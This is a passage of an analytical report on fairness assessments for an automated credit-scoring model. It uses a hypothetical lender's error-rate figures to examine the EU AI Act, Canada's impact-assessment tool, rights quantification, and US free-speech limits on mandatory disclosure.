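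### The lender's figures

Unfair refusals are common enough to be counted. Suppose 10,000 of the 40,000 applicants belong to group B, the ethnic minority that includes most of the lender's seasonal workers, and the other 30,000 belong to group A. Suppose also that the lender knows each applicant's group, though in practice this is often difficult to establish.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
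| Applicants | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Approved | 18,000 (60%) | 4,500 (45%) |
| Would repay a loan | 21,000 (70%) | 6,500 (65%) |
| Would repay, but the lender refuses them | 3,780 (18%) | 2,210 (34%) |

The approval rate in group B is 0.75 times the rate in group A. Part of that gap reflects a real difference in repayment, so the last row is more informative. Among people who would repay, the lender refuses 34% in group B and 18% in group A. The lender refuses 2,210 creditworthy people in group B, 1,040 more than the 1,170 it would refuse at group A's rate.

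In total, the lender turns away 5,990 people a year who would have repaid. Many of these refusals are hard to avoid. Nobody can predict repayment very accurately, and one default can cost as much as the profit on several good loans, so a lender will refuse some people who would probably repay. Comparing the groups isolates the extra burden on group B, which is 1,040 of the refusals. Colorado's repealed act would have addressed only those, but the other 4,950 people also lost a loan they could have repaid.

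### Repayment that nobody observes

In a real assessment, the lender could not look up the 34% in its records. It knows that 4,290 of its group B borrowers repaid and 210 did not, but it doesn't know how many of the 5,500 people it refused would have repaid, because they never had a loan. The rate of wrong refusals could be anywhere from zero, if none of them would have repaid, to 56%, if all of them would have. Another year of the same records would not narrow that range. Retraining the model on those records doesn't help much either, since they include only people the lender approved.

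The most direct way to find out is to lend to some people regardless of their scores. The lender could pick 1,000 applicants from group B at random, approve them all, and wait. If 650 repay, it can check how the model had scored them. Suppose the model would have refused 221 of the 650, which is 34%. The margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 650) ≈ 0.036

or about 3.6 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 30.4% and 37.6%, which means between about 1,980 and 2,440 people a year.

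Of the 550 applicants whom the model would have refused, 329 fail to repay. At a loss of $3,000 each, the experiment costs the lender nearly $1 million, and it leaves 329 people with debts they cannot pay. The lender would also need a similar sample from group A to check the 18%. The experiment is hard to justify for a company with $60 million in revenue.

There are cheaper methods, but each has a bias. The lender can approve a random tenth of the people who score just below its threshold of 620, which shows whether people near the threshold repay but not whether people at 500 would. It can ask a credit bureau which refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid, but this covers only people another lender was willing to trust. It can assume that refused applicants would behave like approved ones with similar files, which is least safe for seasonal workers, whose files the model may misread.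 Or its officers can reread refused applications, but then their own prejudices enter the estimate.

A lender of this size should probably combine the small experiment near the threshold with officers' rereading, and disclose this in the assessment. The margin of error covers only random sampling error, so if the lender had reached 34% by extrapolating from approved borrowers, claiming the figure is accurate to within 3.6 points would be badly misleading.

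### Why the four-fifths rule does not settle the matter

Comparing approval rates avoids the problem of unobserved repayment, and a well-known American rule seems to show how to interpret the result. Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold.

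The rule was only a rule of thumb for employment. The guidelines allowed that a smaller gap might still matter and that a larger one might not, for instance where the numbers were small. A bad ratio was also not conclusive, because an employer could still try to show that its selection criteria were necessary for the job. The rule therefore gives lenders no legal safe harbour for credit decisions that meet the 0.8 ratio.

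The lender could also easily satisfy the rule without helping anyone. It could reach 0.8 by approving 300 more people from group B at random, including many who cannot repay. It could also refuse another 1,125 people from group A, which would lower that group's approval rate to 56.25% and do nothing for group B. Even a model that approved exactly the people who would repay could fail the rule. If 70% of group A and 50% of group B would repay, the model would approve them at those rates, giving a ratio of 0.71.

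Other fairness measures also conflict with one another. *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025), a doctoral thesis on hiring software, notes that a model cannot satisfy all the common group measures at once when the groups differ in their underlying rates. For example, if the lender's model refused the same share of good borrowers in both groups and approved the same share of bad ones, it would still approve only 56% of group B, against 60% of group A, and a slightly smaller share of group B's approved borrowers would repay.

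The lender therefore has to choose a main measure and explain why. The rate of wrong refusals is the best choice here because it measures the harm that the assessment identified, though it is much harder to estimate than an approval rate.

### The order of measures in Article 9(5)

Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act sets the order in which the developer of a high-risk system must deal with risks. The developer must first eliminate or reduce them through the system's design, as far as this is technically feasible. For risks that it cannot eliminate, it should add suitable mitigation and control measures. It must also give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. This order prevents a developer from leaving a fixable fault in the model and only disclosing it in the manual.

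This order also makes practical sense. A design change affects every application, even when staff are busy, whereas a control works only when staff have time for it, and a warning only when somebody reads it and knows what to do. The article binds the vendor, but the lender can use the same order for its own measures. It will need such measures, since Punzi and colleagues describe the Act's technical requirements as only a first level of conformity, with the rest depending on how the deploying organisation arranges its work.

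Suppose the vendor finds that the model relies heavily on how many employers an applicant has had in the past three years. This is a proxy variable, meaning that it is closely related to membership of group B without recording it. The two are related because seasonal workers change employers often. The number of employers adds little to the model's predictions beyond what income and debts provide, so the vendor removes it. The share of creditworthy people in group B whom the model refuses then falls from 34% to 24%, or by 650 people. The model also approves 60 more people who will default, which harms them as well as the lender.

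Officers then reread every refusal with a score between 600 and 619, in both groups. In group B, they spend 250 hours on 1,000 files and approve 130 more creditworthy applicants, which lowers the rate to 22%, or 1,430 people. The last step is information and training. The vendor warns in its instructions that the model is weak on irregular incomes, and officers practise on files from seasonal workers. The lender shouldn't count any reduction from this step until it has measured one.

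At group A's rate of 18%, the lender would refuse 1,170 people in group B, so 260 of the original 1,040 extra refusals remain. This assumes that group A's rate stays at 18%, but officers are also rereading that group's borderline files. If its rate falls to 17%, the number of extra refusals rises to 325, although nobody in group B is worse off.

The estimate of 260 extra refusals is also uncertain. The lender can rescore its earlier sample with the new model, without a further experiment, but that sample has only 650 creditworthy applicants from each group. The remaining gap of 4 points therefore has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, and the true number of extra refusals could be anywhere from zero to about 540. Halving that margin would require samples four times as large. The lender can be confident that the measures helped, because a fall of 12 points is far too large to be luck,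 but it can't conclude that the disparity has gone. Reporting that "no statistically significant difference remains" would be accurate, but most readers would wrongly take it to mean that the lender had shown there was no disparity.

These results show a fault in the lender's own policy, which bars the model from running if officers would overturn more than 3% of its refusals in any listed group. The model still refuses about 4,800 people in group B before officers review the files, and officers overturn 130 of those refusals, or 2.7%. The model therefore passes, but the lender continues to refuse 1,430 people who would have repaid, because most of them look as risky to an officer as they do to the model. The policy also needs a limit on the gap in wrong refusals.

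### What "acceptable" can mean, and who decides

Article 9(5) requires the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to be acceptable. The second requirement is easy to overlook. For example, a seasonal worker may have an irregular income, a short credit history and a handwritten payslip that the website rejects. Each problem might be tolerable on its own, but together they exclude the worker nearly every time.

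Neither the article nor the draft European standard sets an acceptable level of risk, so several readings are possible, and they lead to different decisions about the lender's 260.

One way to judge the remaining risk is against a limit that the lender sets before it sees the results. A model with a gap of 4 points passes if the limit is 5 points and fails if it is 3. A limit set in advance is clear and hard to manipulate, but the judgment then depends on how the lender chose it.

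The lender could instead compare the model with manual review. If loan officers would refuse 26% of creditworthy applicants in group B, the model's 22% is an improvement, and rejecting the model would hurt the people the lender is worried about. But past practice is a low standard if it was discriminatory.

Under a cost test, a risk is acceptable once further measures would cost more than they are worth. Suppose officers also reread the files with scores between 580 and 599. In group B that means another 1,000 files and 250 hours, or $10,000 at $40 an hour, and it saves ten more people from wrongful refusal at $1,000 each. If the lender earns $400 on a typical loan, it will not pay for the extra review. But a borrower who has to pay 20% interest elsewhere instead of 10%, on $8,000 over three years, loses about $1,400. The review is worth paying for once that loss is counted, so a lender that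 considers only its own accounts can apply the test honestly and still get the wrong answer.

Some risks may be unacceptable regardless of the estimated harm. If the vendor discovered that the model used ethnicity directly to lower scores, most people would tell the lender to switch it off without first asking how many refusals this had caused.

Article 9(5) does not say who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The duty is the developer's, so the developer judges first, and a supervisory authority can disagree later. But the developer can judge only the model, so the lender must also judge the risk of its own use. The lender's board is better placed to do this than the head of lending, if it sees the number of people affected, the uncertainty, and the cost of the next measure. The applicants who will bear the remaining risk do not take part in either judgement. Consulting them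 during the assessment gives them some influence, provided the lender asks what they would consider tolerable as well as what could go wrong.

### How Canada scores a system

Canada's federal government uses a points system, so its officials don't have to define acceptable risk anew for every project. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points, and the mitigation answers to at most 77. A department deducts 15% from its raw score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, and nothing otherwise. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system is assigned.

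The government amended the directive behind the tool on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The requirements in the table are in both the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and the consultation draft of the amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The adopted wording may differ in its details.

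| Level | Score | Outside review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide | None in 2023; assistant deputy minister in the draft |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert, with published findings | The system may decide | None in 2023; assistant deputy minister in the draft |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert, with published findings | A person | Deputy head of the department |
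| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts, with published findings | A person | Treasury Board |

From level II upwards, departments must also analyse how the system could affect different population groups. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists requirements that apply at every level, including testing for accuracy and bias before launch and checking that the data are relevant and up to date.

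Suppose a Canadian department buys the vendor's model to help decide on farm loans, and the department's answers give a raw score of 95. That is 56% of the maximum of 169, which puts the system at level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, or 80.5%, it deducts 15% from the raw score. This lowers the score to 80.75, or 48% of the maximum, and moves the system to level II. With 61 points, or 79.2%, the system would have stayed at level III.

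One mitigation point therefore determines whether a person must make the final decision on every farm loan. This is awkward because a department that earns credit for its safeguards may no longer have to keep one of the most important ones. At least a department cannot reach the 80% needed for the deduction by doing only one or two things well. The measures required at a given level don't automatically lower that level; the department has to complete a new assessment first.

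The treatment of missing knowledge is harder to defend. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard adds no points, but it means an unknown risk is scored as if it were the lowest possible. If the department missed risks worth 12 of its 95 points, it would record 83 points, or 49%, and be placed at level II without any credit for mitigation.

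Adding up the points also gives severity less weight. The questions about impact, which cover rights, health, economic interests and how reversible a decision is, carry at most 52 points, and those about data carry 55. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points anywhere else would score 31% and be at level II, which a method that put severity first would not allow. In practice such a system would score points elsewhere too, but the total still measures how many kinds of risk a project has at least as much as how serious they are.

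In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage benefit claims, the raw score was 30 and the mitigation score 29, so the department got no deduction and the system was at level I. Because of that level, it needed no outside review or public notice. The department had used an older version of the questionnaire. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes how the government has revised the scoring over the years, so a score of 30 may not mean the same thing in different years.

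The tool would give the lender a free and fairly quick way to decide which of its systems needs attention first, but it would not show how many people the credit model wrongly refuses.

### Whether harm to rights can be put in numbers

Some legal scholars doubt that anyone should score harm to rights, because they think measuring the value of a fundamental right contradicts the idea of having one. Gasiola and colleagues find this objection in work by Gellert, by Yeung and Bygrave, and by Malgieri and Santos, and try to answer it. Yeung and Bygrave treat rights as moral boundaries on what companies and public bodies may do. On that view, the lender crosses the boundary if it discriminates against even one person, so it should not be asking whether 260 extra refusals are few enough. The Commission took a more limited position in 2021, when it said that the AI Act's impact on fundamental rights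 could not be quantified, at least not in money.

One argument for comparing harms to rights is that the law already depends on such comparisons. The EU AI Act regulates some systems strictly and leaves others alone, so somebody has to estimate which are more dangerous. Courts assess how serious an interference with a right is when they decide whether it is proportionate, and they implicitly rank rights whenever they let one outweigh another. The Act's bans can also depend on a system's purpose. For example, it forbids emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues propose weighing the possible harm to rights against the system's purpose, and then weighing the remaining risk against the burden of regulation. They accept that the harm always outweighs the purpose when a system violates the core of a right.

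With that concession, the two sides are closer than they first appear. Malgieri and Santos are hard to place on either side because they also propose judging severity partly by how the affected people perceive the harm. The disagreement is mostly about cases outside the core of a right, which probably include a lender's slightly unequal error rates.

One weakness of the reply is its use of rankings. A ranking can show that losing a home is worse than paying more interest, but not how many times worse, and calculating expected risk requires that number. Courts' rankings are therefore not enough for the proposed balancing, which starts from expected risk. Several scholars have suggested coarse scales with fixed steps, but the size of those steps is an assumption. The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, and the ban doesn't depend on how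 likely harm is in a given case. Gasiola and colleagues take this as a sign of a calculation that puts severity first, but it fits the idea of a moral boundary at least as well.

Counting the people affected is much less controversial than scoring the harm to them, and the lender's main figures are counts. People who see rights as boundaries need such counts too, because a single refusal can't show that the lender turns away creditworthy people in group B nearly twice as often as in group A. The critics' case is stronger if the lender then assigns points to each refusal and concludes that cheaper loans for everyone else outweigh the remaining 260 refusals. In doing so, the lender decides whose interests count and by how much, but the formula makes that decision look like a measurement.

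Both sides have reason to worry about who picks the method. Gasiola and colleagues call it "risk hacking" when developers and deployers choose whichever interpretation makes their system look safe, and they recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. After taking its measures, the lender could truthfully report that group B's approval rate is 0.89 times group A's, or that officers overturn fewer than 3% of the model's refusals in group B. It could also truthfully report that the gap in wrong refusals is 4 points, with a margin of error of 4.3, or that it still turns away 1,430 creditworthy people from group B every year. If it has to give only one of these figures, it will probably choose one of the first two.

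## Why regulators require mitigation measures to be made public

Lawmakers have mostly justified publication requirements in general terms. According to Recital 131 of the EU AI Act, the EU's database of high-risk systems is meant to help the authorities and increase transparency towards the public. California's legislature wrote in the findings of SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, that transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. European data protection authorities also mentioned trust and accountability in 2017, when they encouraged organisations to publish at least a summary of their data protection impact assessments. These reasons don't explain how publication would help an applicant whom a lender's model wrongly refused, especially since a lender that can choose among several truthful figures will tend to publish the flattering one. Scholars,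 advocates and courts have provided most of that explanation.

### Checks by outsiders

Publication lets people outside government check claims that a regulator has no time to check. Suppose 2,000 companies send their assessments to an agency whose five specialists have a total of about 8,000 working hours a year. If a proper reading takes 40 hours, they can read 200 assessments, or one in ten. Journalists, researchers and debt charities could read some of the others at no cost to the state. This argument comes mainly from scholars, and Reisman and colleagues based their 2018 proposal for public agencies on it. FRA's remark that data protection authorities are overstretched supports it.

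Outsiders can check a published claim only if they can observe something to compare it with. Most US mortgage lenders must report data on each application, and researchers can analyse much of it, but no similar duty covers personal loans. To check the lender's approval rates, an outsider would have to survey refused applicants or send in test applications. Outsiders cannot check the lender's claim that its officers reread refusals that score between 600 and 619. The officers themselves can, and one who knows that nobody has reread a file since March can compare the published claim with the facts.

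Publishing an impact assessment in full may discourage candour. Suppose a lender's draft records that the lender refuses 1,040 more creditworthy people in group B than it would at group A's rate, and that a loan officer considered fifteen minutes too short to review an irregular file. If the lender publishes the whole document, a lawyer for a refused applicant can quote both passages. The head of lending then has a reason to delete them, or to avoid measuring the gap at all.

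The fear that publication will make companies less candid is a good argument against publishing whole assessments but a weaker one against publishing summaries. The European authorities advised in 2017 that a published version could leave out security details and trade secrets. A summary doesn't remove the fear completely, because an American court can order a company to hand over its internal documents in a lawsuit whether or not it has published anything. But since that risk exists anyway, publishing a summary reduces candour less than it might seem. The worst response would be for companies not to measure at all, and a law can deal with that by specifying which figures they have to produce.

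### Promises that a regulator can enforce

Once the lender has told the public what it does, a regulator can act if the claim is false. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Since the late 1990s it has applied this standard to companies that broke their own privacy policies. The lender has no banking licence, so the FTC has jurisdiction over it. Some AI laws also enforce public commitments directly. SB 53, for example, penalises large developers that do not follow their published safety frameworks.

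A public promise to mitigate a risk has to be specific enough that someone could show it was broken. For example, someone with access to a lender's logs could disprove the claim that "an officer spends at least fifteen minutes on every file with an irregular income," but could not use them to disprove a general statement like "We are committed to fair lending."

This gives companies a reason to write the second kind of sentence. In *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, a blog post about a social media statute, law professor Goldman doubts that anyone will benefit from the disclosures that survived a court challenge, especially once compliance teams "water down" the text. The threat of enforcement can make this worse. A lawyer who reviews the lender's draft will delete the fifteen minutes, because that number creates a legal risk and the commitment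 to fairness creates almost none.

Vague disclosures can also do harm. A rejected applicant who reads that "human oversight" protects every decision may assume that a person has already checked the refusal, and may not appeal.

The best reply is that a law should specify what the company must disclose. If the lender has to state how many refusals officers reread and how many they reversed, omitting the numbers is itself a violation. Deception law handles false numbers fairly well, though it can do little about a company that promises nothing.

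### Knowing that there is something to contest

People can't challenge a practice they have never heard of, as one member of the public told FRA's researchers about police systems. A seasonal worker who is refused credit learns from the individual notice required by Colorado's new law that software played a part, but not that the lender refuses a larger share of creditworthy applicants in group B than in group A.

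A public statement could show that pattern, but very few applicants will read it. To help them, disclosure depends on charities, unions and journalists reading the statement on their behalf, and on an appeal process that can change the result. If the lender publishes the gap but automatically rejects every appeal, the worker will be better informed but still won't get a loan.

Disclosure may also help people cheat. A thief who learns that a fraud filter stops transfers above $2,000 will send $1,900. Disclosure creates this problem when people can change the system's inputs without changing the facts it is meant to detect. If loan applicants learn that a lender's website rejects photographed payslips, they will type in their income and the lender will get better information. But if they learn that claiming seasonal work sends their file to a human reviewer, some salaried applicants will falsely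 claim it to get that review.

A lender can usually avoid helping applicants game its model by describing a measure and its results while keeping the exact trigger secret. The EU AI Act similarly puts registrations of systems for law enforcement, migration and border control in a non-public part of its database. In ordinary lending, the objection that disclosure helps people game the system is fairly weak anyway, because US law already requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons, from which they can learn what improves their chances. The objection is much stronger for a safeguard that stops people from using a powerful model to plan an attack, because one success could be enough.

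### Comparing suppliers and learning from them

Published information can help buyers choose. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. Federal judge Jesus Bernal reasoned that such summaries give the public information relevant to comparing models on the market, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold's *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026). In a brief supporting the law, the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argued that users need the information as citizens as well as consumers (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

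A lender can compare vendors only if they report the same things. If one vendor publishes a ratio of approval rates, another the share of refusals that officers overturn, and a third the gap in wrong refusals, the lender can't rank them. Comparison also works only if the lender cares about the result. Because the lender bears the losses from defaults while applicants bear the harm from wrong refusals, a well-informed lender could deliberately buy the model that is worst for group B. Applicants can compare lenders too, but those whom the model refuses most often have the fewest lenders to choose from.

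Companies could also learn from one another's measures. If the lender reports that its website was rejecting handwritten payslips, other lenders can check whether theirs do the same. Regulators learn too, and Selbst argues for impact assessments partly because regulators need such information to write rules. For ordinary decision systems, this reason comes mostly from scholars. Companies would learn little from statements that only mention human oversight. They need others to publish failures as well as successes, which few will do voluntarily.

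Companies may object that disclosures meant to support comparison and learning would expose trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports that xAI told a court AB 2013 would "eviscerate" trade secret protection and force it to share valuable data without compensation. The statute, however, requires companies to disclose general sources and approximate sizes, which they may give as ranges, but not the data itself.

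Most mitigation measures are not worth keeping secret, since a rival gains little from learning that loan officers reread borderline files. But some have commercial value. If a vendor spent $500,000 discovering that the number of recent employers was a proxy for group B and had to disclose this, its competitors could remove the same variable for almost nothing. Applicants at other lenders would benefit because the vendor lost its advantage. A law cannot remove this conflict, however it is drafted, but it can limit it by letting the vendor withhold the details of the measure but not its existence. Colorado's 2024 text would also have required a deployer that withheld information from a consumer to say so and give the basis for withholding it.

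### The free-speech objection in the United States

An American company can also argue that a duty to publish violates the First Amendment, which protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak. The outcome depends heavily on which of three tests a judge applies.

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive this test. Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. It requires a substantial state interest, which the law must directly advance without going further than necessary. The most lenient test is named after *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, and covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". These disclosures need only be reasonably related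 to a substantial state interest and not unduly burdensome, and most disclosure laws survive this test.

The requirement that a disclosure be "uncontroversial" has become harder to meet since 2018. That year, the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion was controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how courts have extended this reasoning to science. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a notice about mobile phone radiation in 2019, but courts later struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

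*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how often they acted on each. The state wanted to help consumers decide where to get and share news. A district court applied the lenient test and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in September 2024, holding that the reports on content categories were probably non-commercial speech and that requiring them would probably fail strict scrutiny. The judges did not accept that a law is constitutional just because it only requires transparency, and asked "transparency into what?" These reports would have revealed a company's opinions on bitterly disputed subjects.

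The court also rejected the idea that a disclosure is commercial whenever it might influence a customer. Otherwise, a state could force a company to reveal its managers' political affiliations, because some customers care about those too. The court gave an example of a narrower duty, under which a company would disclose whether it moderated a category of content without having to define the category, but it did not rule that such a duty would be lawful. It also did not rule on the separate duties to report the terms of service and describe how the company enforces them. The case ended in February 2025 with a settlement in which California conceded that the law violated the First Amendment, according to Courthouse News' *X Corp., California reach agreement in free speech case* (2025). The concession covered the disputed reports, and some of the other provisions survived.

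*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to the lender's situation because it involved an impact assessment. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online businesses to assess, before launching a service that children were likely to use, whether it could expose children to harmful content, contact or conduct. The business then had to write a plan, with a timetable, to reduce the risks. In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction against this duty. In the state's example, a service shows more material on eating disorders to a pupil who has researched them for a school project. The company can't assess that risk without deciding which material is harmful. The court concluded that the law forced companies to give opinions on a controversial question and then to act as censors for the state.

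In March 2026 the same Ninth Circuit judges left the assessment duty blocked but lifted the injunction against the Act as a whole (*Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, 2026). NetChoice, a trade association of large technology companies, had not shown the full range of businesses and activities the law covered, so the court could not weigh the unconstitutional applications against the lawful ones. The case went back to the district court, where NetChoice may renew its challenge, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Under the same requirement, a chatbot company that wanted to strike down the whole of a broad AI law would also have to show how the law affects lenders, landlords and hospitals.

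xAI has brought two suits over AI disclosure. In the California case, Bernal refused in March 2026 to block AB 2013. The judge considered the training-data summaries probably commercial speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, because they were so far from the misleading advertisements for which the Supreme Court had used the lenient test. It was too early, in Bernal's view, to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary, and xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. The law remained in force while xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The parties were still filing briefs in the summer of 2026.

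The Colorado suit challenged the 2024 act itself. xAI's main complaint was that the ban on algorithmic discrimination would force it to change the output of its model, Grok. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* reports that xAI also considered the act biased towards one viewpoint, because its definition of discrimination exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* summarises a separate claim about compelled disclosures. The act required developers to tell deployers, the public and the attorney general how they evaluated and reduced discrimination, so xAI would have had to describe its work using a definition it disputed.

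The legislature repealed the act before any court ruled on that claim, so the suit has not settled whether a state can require the kind of public statement that Colorado's act contained. The Ninth Circuit's rulings would not settle the question there either, because they do not bind courts in Colorado, which is in a different federal circuit. Under the replacement, developers may provide their documentation through public release notes but do not have to, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

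### Which duties look safer

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, to tie each disclosure to a product or its use, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue.

Counts are probably the safest disclosures. The lender could report how many applications it scored, how many refusals applicants appealed and how many it reversed. In the 2024 NetChoice decision, the court contrasted the children's assessment with a California rule that requires businesses handling ten million consumers' data to disclose how many privacy requests they receive. The court described those counts as purely factual and saw little resemblance between them and the assessment.

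Requiring a lender to describe the measures it already has should also be fairly safe legally, since those measures are part of its lending terms. The judges in *X Corp.* accepted that a company's existing terms and policies may be commercial speech, but they distinguished these from the company's opinions about them and its reasons for them.

Measured risks are harder to classify. The NetChoice judges wrote that a duty to measure and disclose certain risks created by a company's services "might not create a problem". They objected to the kind of risk involved, which was children's exposure to disfavoured speech. That objection has little force against a duty to disclose the risks of a credit model, because a wrongly refused loan is not a harm caused by speech. But a lender can only estimate how many of the people it refused would have repaid. To avoid publishing the estimate, it could point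 to disagreement over the method, much as opponents of the cancer warnings pointed to disagreement among scientists. A requirement to publish approval rates by group would be easier to defend in court, but readers would learn less about unfair refusals.

A duty to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable looks hardest to defend in court, because the developer has to give an opinion. It would be even harder to defend if a chatbot developer had to judge whether the chatbot's answers were harmful. SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act require statements about the risks of powerful models, and the AB 2013 appeal could influence how courts treat those requirements.

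These distinctions suit some purposes of disclosure well, because facts are easier to check than opinions and a law that requires numbers leaves less room for vague reassurance. But they reduce accountability for decisions. If readers learn that 260 extra refusals remain but not why the lender's board accepted them, they can't tell whether the board considered another round of reviews or never discussed it.

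### Publication or confidential filing

A state could instead require companies to submit their assessments to a regulator in confidence. This avoids most of the problems with trade secrets and cheating, but companies may still challenge the requirement under the First Amendment. California's assessments of risks to children were confidential, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2024 that the duty to write them was still compelled speech. Confidentiality could help the state show that it had kept the burden small, but it could also weaken the state's case, because documents that only the regulator may read do little to inform the public.

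| Purpose or concern | Public statement | Confidential filing |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | Anyone can try, usually from a summary | The regulator can see the evidence, if it has the staff |
| Enforcing promises | Deception law covers claims made to consumers | Depends on penalties for false filings |
| Contesting decisions | Charities and applicants can discover a pattern | No help unless the regulator acts |
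| Comparing suppliers | Possible if the figures match | Not possible |
| Learning | Companies and regulators | The regulator, and others if it publishes findings |
| Trade secrets and cheating | Companies must leave some details out | Little risk unless the file leaks |
| Candour | Authors expect critics | Better, though a lawsuit may still expose the file |
| US free speech | Compelled speech | Also compelled speech |

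Filing with the regulator and publishing work better together. The lender could file the full assessment, including the officer's objection and the names of the variables it tested, and publish a short summary with prescribed figures. The regulator would then compare a random sample of summaries with the files. If it checked 200 of 2,000 summaries each year, a company that published false figures every year would have a 41% chance of being sampled at least once in five years. The chance of a check would be higher if the regulator also followed up complaints from people who had read the summaries.

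Colorado's 2024 text came close to this arrangement, except that the attorney general would have seen the underlying documents only on request. California's privacy regulations keep risk assessments out of public view, so their value to anyone outside the company depends on how many the state agency asks for and reads. If an agency has no staff to read the assessments, they can still be used as evidence after a scandal, but they will not help prevent one.

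## Writing the public statement

A lender that files its full assessment and publishes a short summary still has to decide what to include in the summary. The laws on high-risk systems offer little guidance beyond a list of topics, and no law in the table below requires a private company to disclose how many people its system has harmed. New York City's rules for hiring tools come closer, because the audit summaries that employers publish must include selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity.

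### Who sees what

| Regime | The public | The regulator | The deployer | The person affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | Types of system and how the company manages discrimination risks; from deployers, also the data they use | Policy, assessments and records on request; discovered discrimination within 90 days | The developer's documentation | Notice before the decision; reasons, correction and appeal after a refusal |
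| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Nothing | No routine reports | The developer's documentation | Notice of use; an explanation within 30 days of a refusal |
| South Korea | Main points of the risk, explanation and user protection plans; a named manager | The full compliance file on request | The developer's records of its risk measures | Advance notice; an explanation where feasible |
| EU AI Act | The developer's database entry; public bodies' summaries of their assessments | The completed FRIA template | Instructions for use | Notice of use; an explanation of the decision on request |
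| Canada | The assessment results | The same results; Treasury Board approves level IV systems | The department is the deployer and does the assessment | A notice, and reasons for a refusal, from level II upwards |
| California | Nothing | A summary filing; the full assessment on request | The facts it needs for its own assessment | Notice, access and opting out |

Under section 6-1-1702(4) of the Colorado General Assembly's text, a developer had to summarise the types of high-risk system it currently supplied and how it managed the foreseeable risks of discrimination. It could do this on its website or in a public inventory. Section 6-1-1703(5) required deployers to publish a similar statement about the systems they used, which also had to explain "in detail, the nature, source, and extent" of the information they collected and used.

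The lender would therefore have had to give the public details about its data but only a summary of its safeguards. It could have written one sentence about "regular testing and human review" and two pages on credit bureau records. Neither section required disclosure of test results or the remaining risk. The developer had to keep its statement accurate and update it within ninety days of a substantial modification, while the deployer only had to update its statement "periodically".

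The act set a higher standard for the notice to each applicant than for the website statement. The notice had to be in plain language, in every language in which the lender normally gave consumers contracts and notices, and in a format accessible to people with disabilities. It also had to explain how to find the website statement. The lender should write both texts to this standard, because an applicant who relies on a Spanish notice may not understand a website statement in legal English.

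South Korea's duty is in force and goes further. Chambers (2025), a legal publisher, lists the four items that the September 2025 draft decree required on a company's website:

- the main contents of the risk management plan, including the policies and the organisation behind them;
- the main contents of the standards and methods for explaining the system's results;
- the measures that protect users;
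- the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system.

The final rules kept all four, according to Eichen, who examined the decree and its guidelines for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The guidelines add that a company using another firm's AI should post which department provides explanations, how it provides them, and how users can request them. The government amended the decree again in July 2026. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes that amendment as supplying details for changes to the Act on matters such as training data and research institutes, and mentions no change to the website notice.

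The named manager is probably the most useful of the four items for a refused applicant. Colorado's website statement did not have to include contact details. But the Korean notice covers plans rather than results, so a company can comply without revealing whether its measures work. The penalty for ignoring the duty is also mild. The science ministry would first order the company to correct the violation, and the company would face a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) only if it disobeyed that order.

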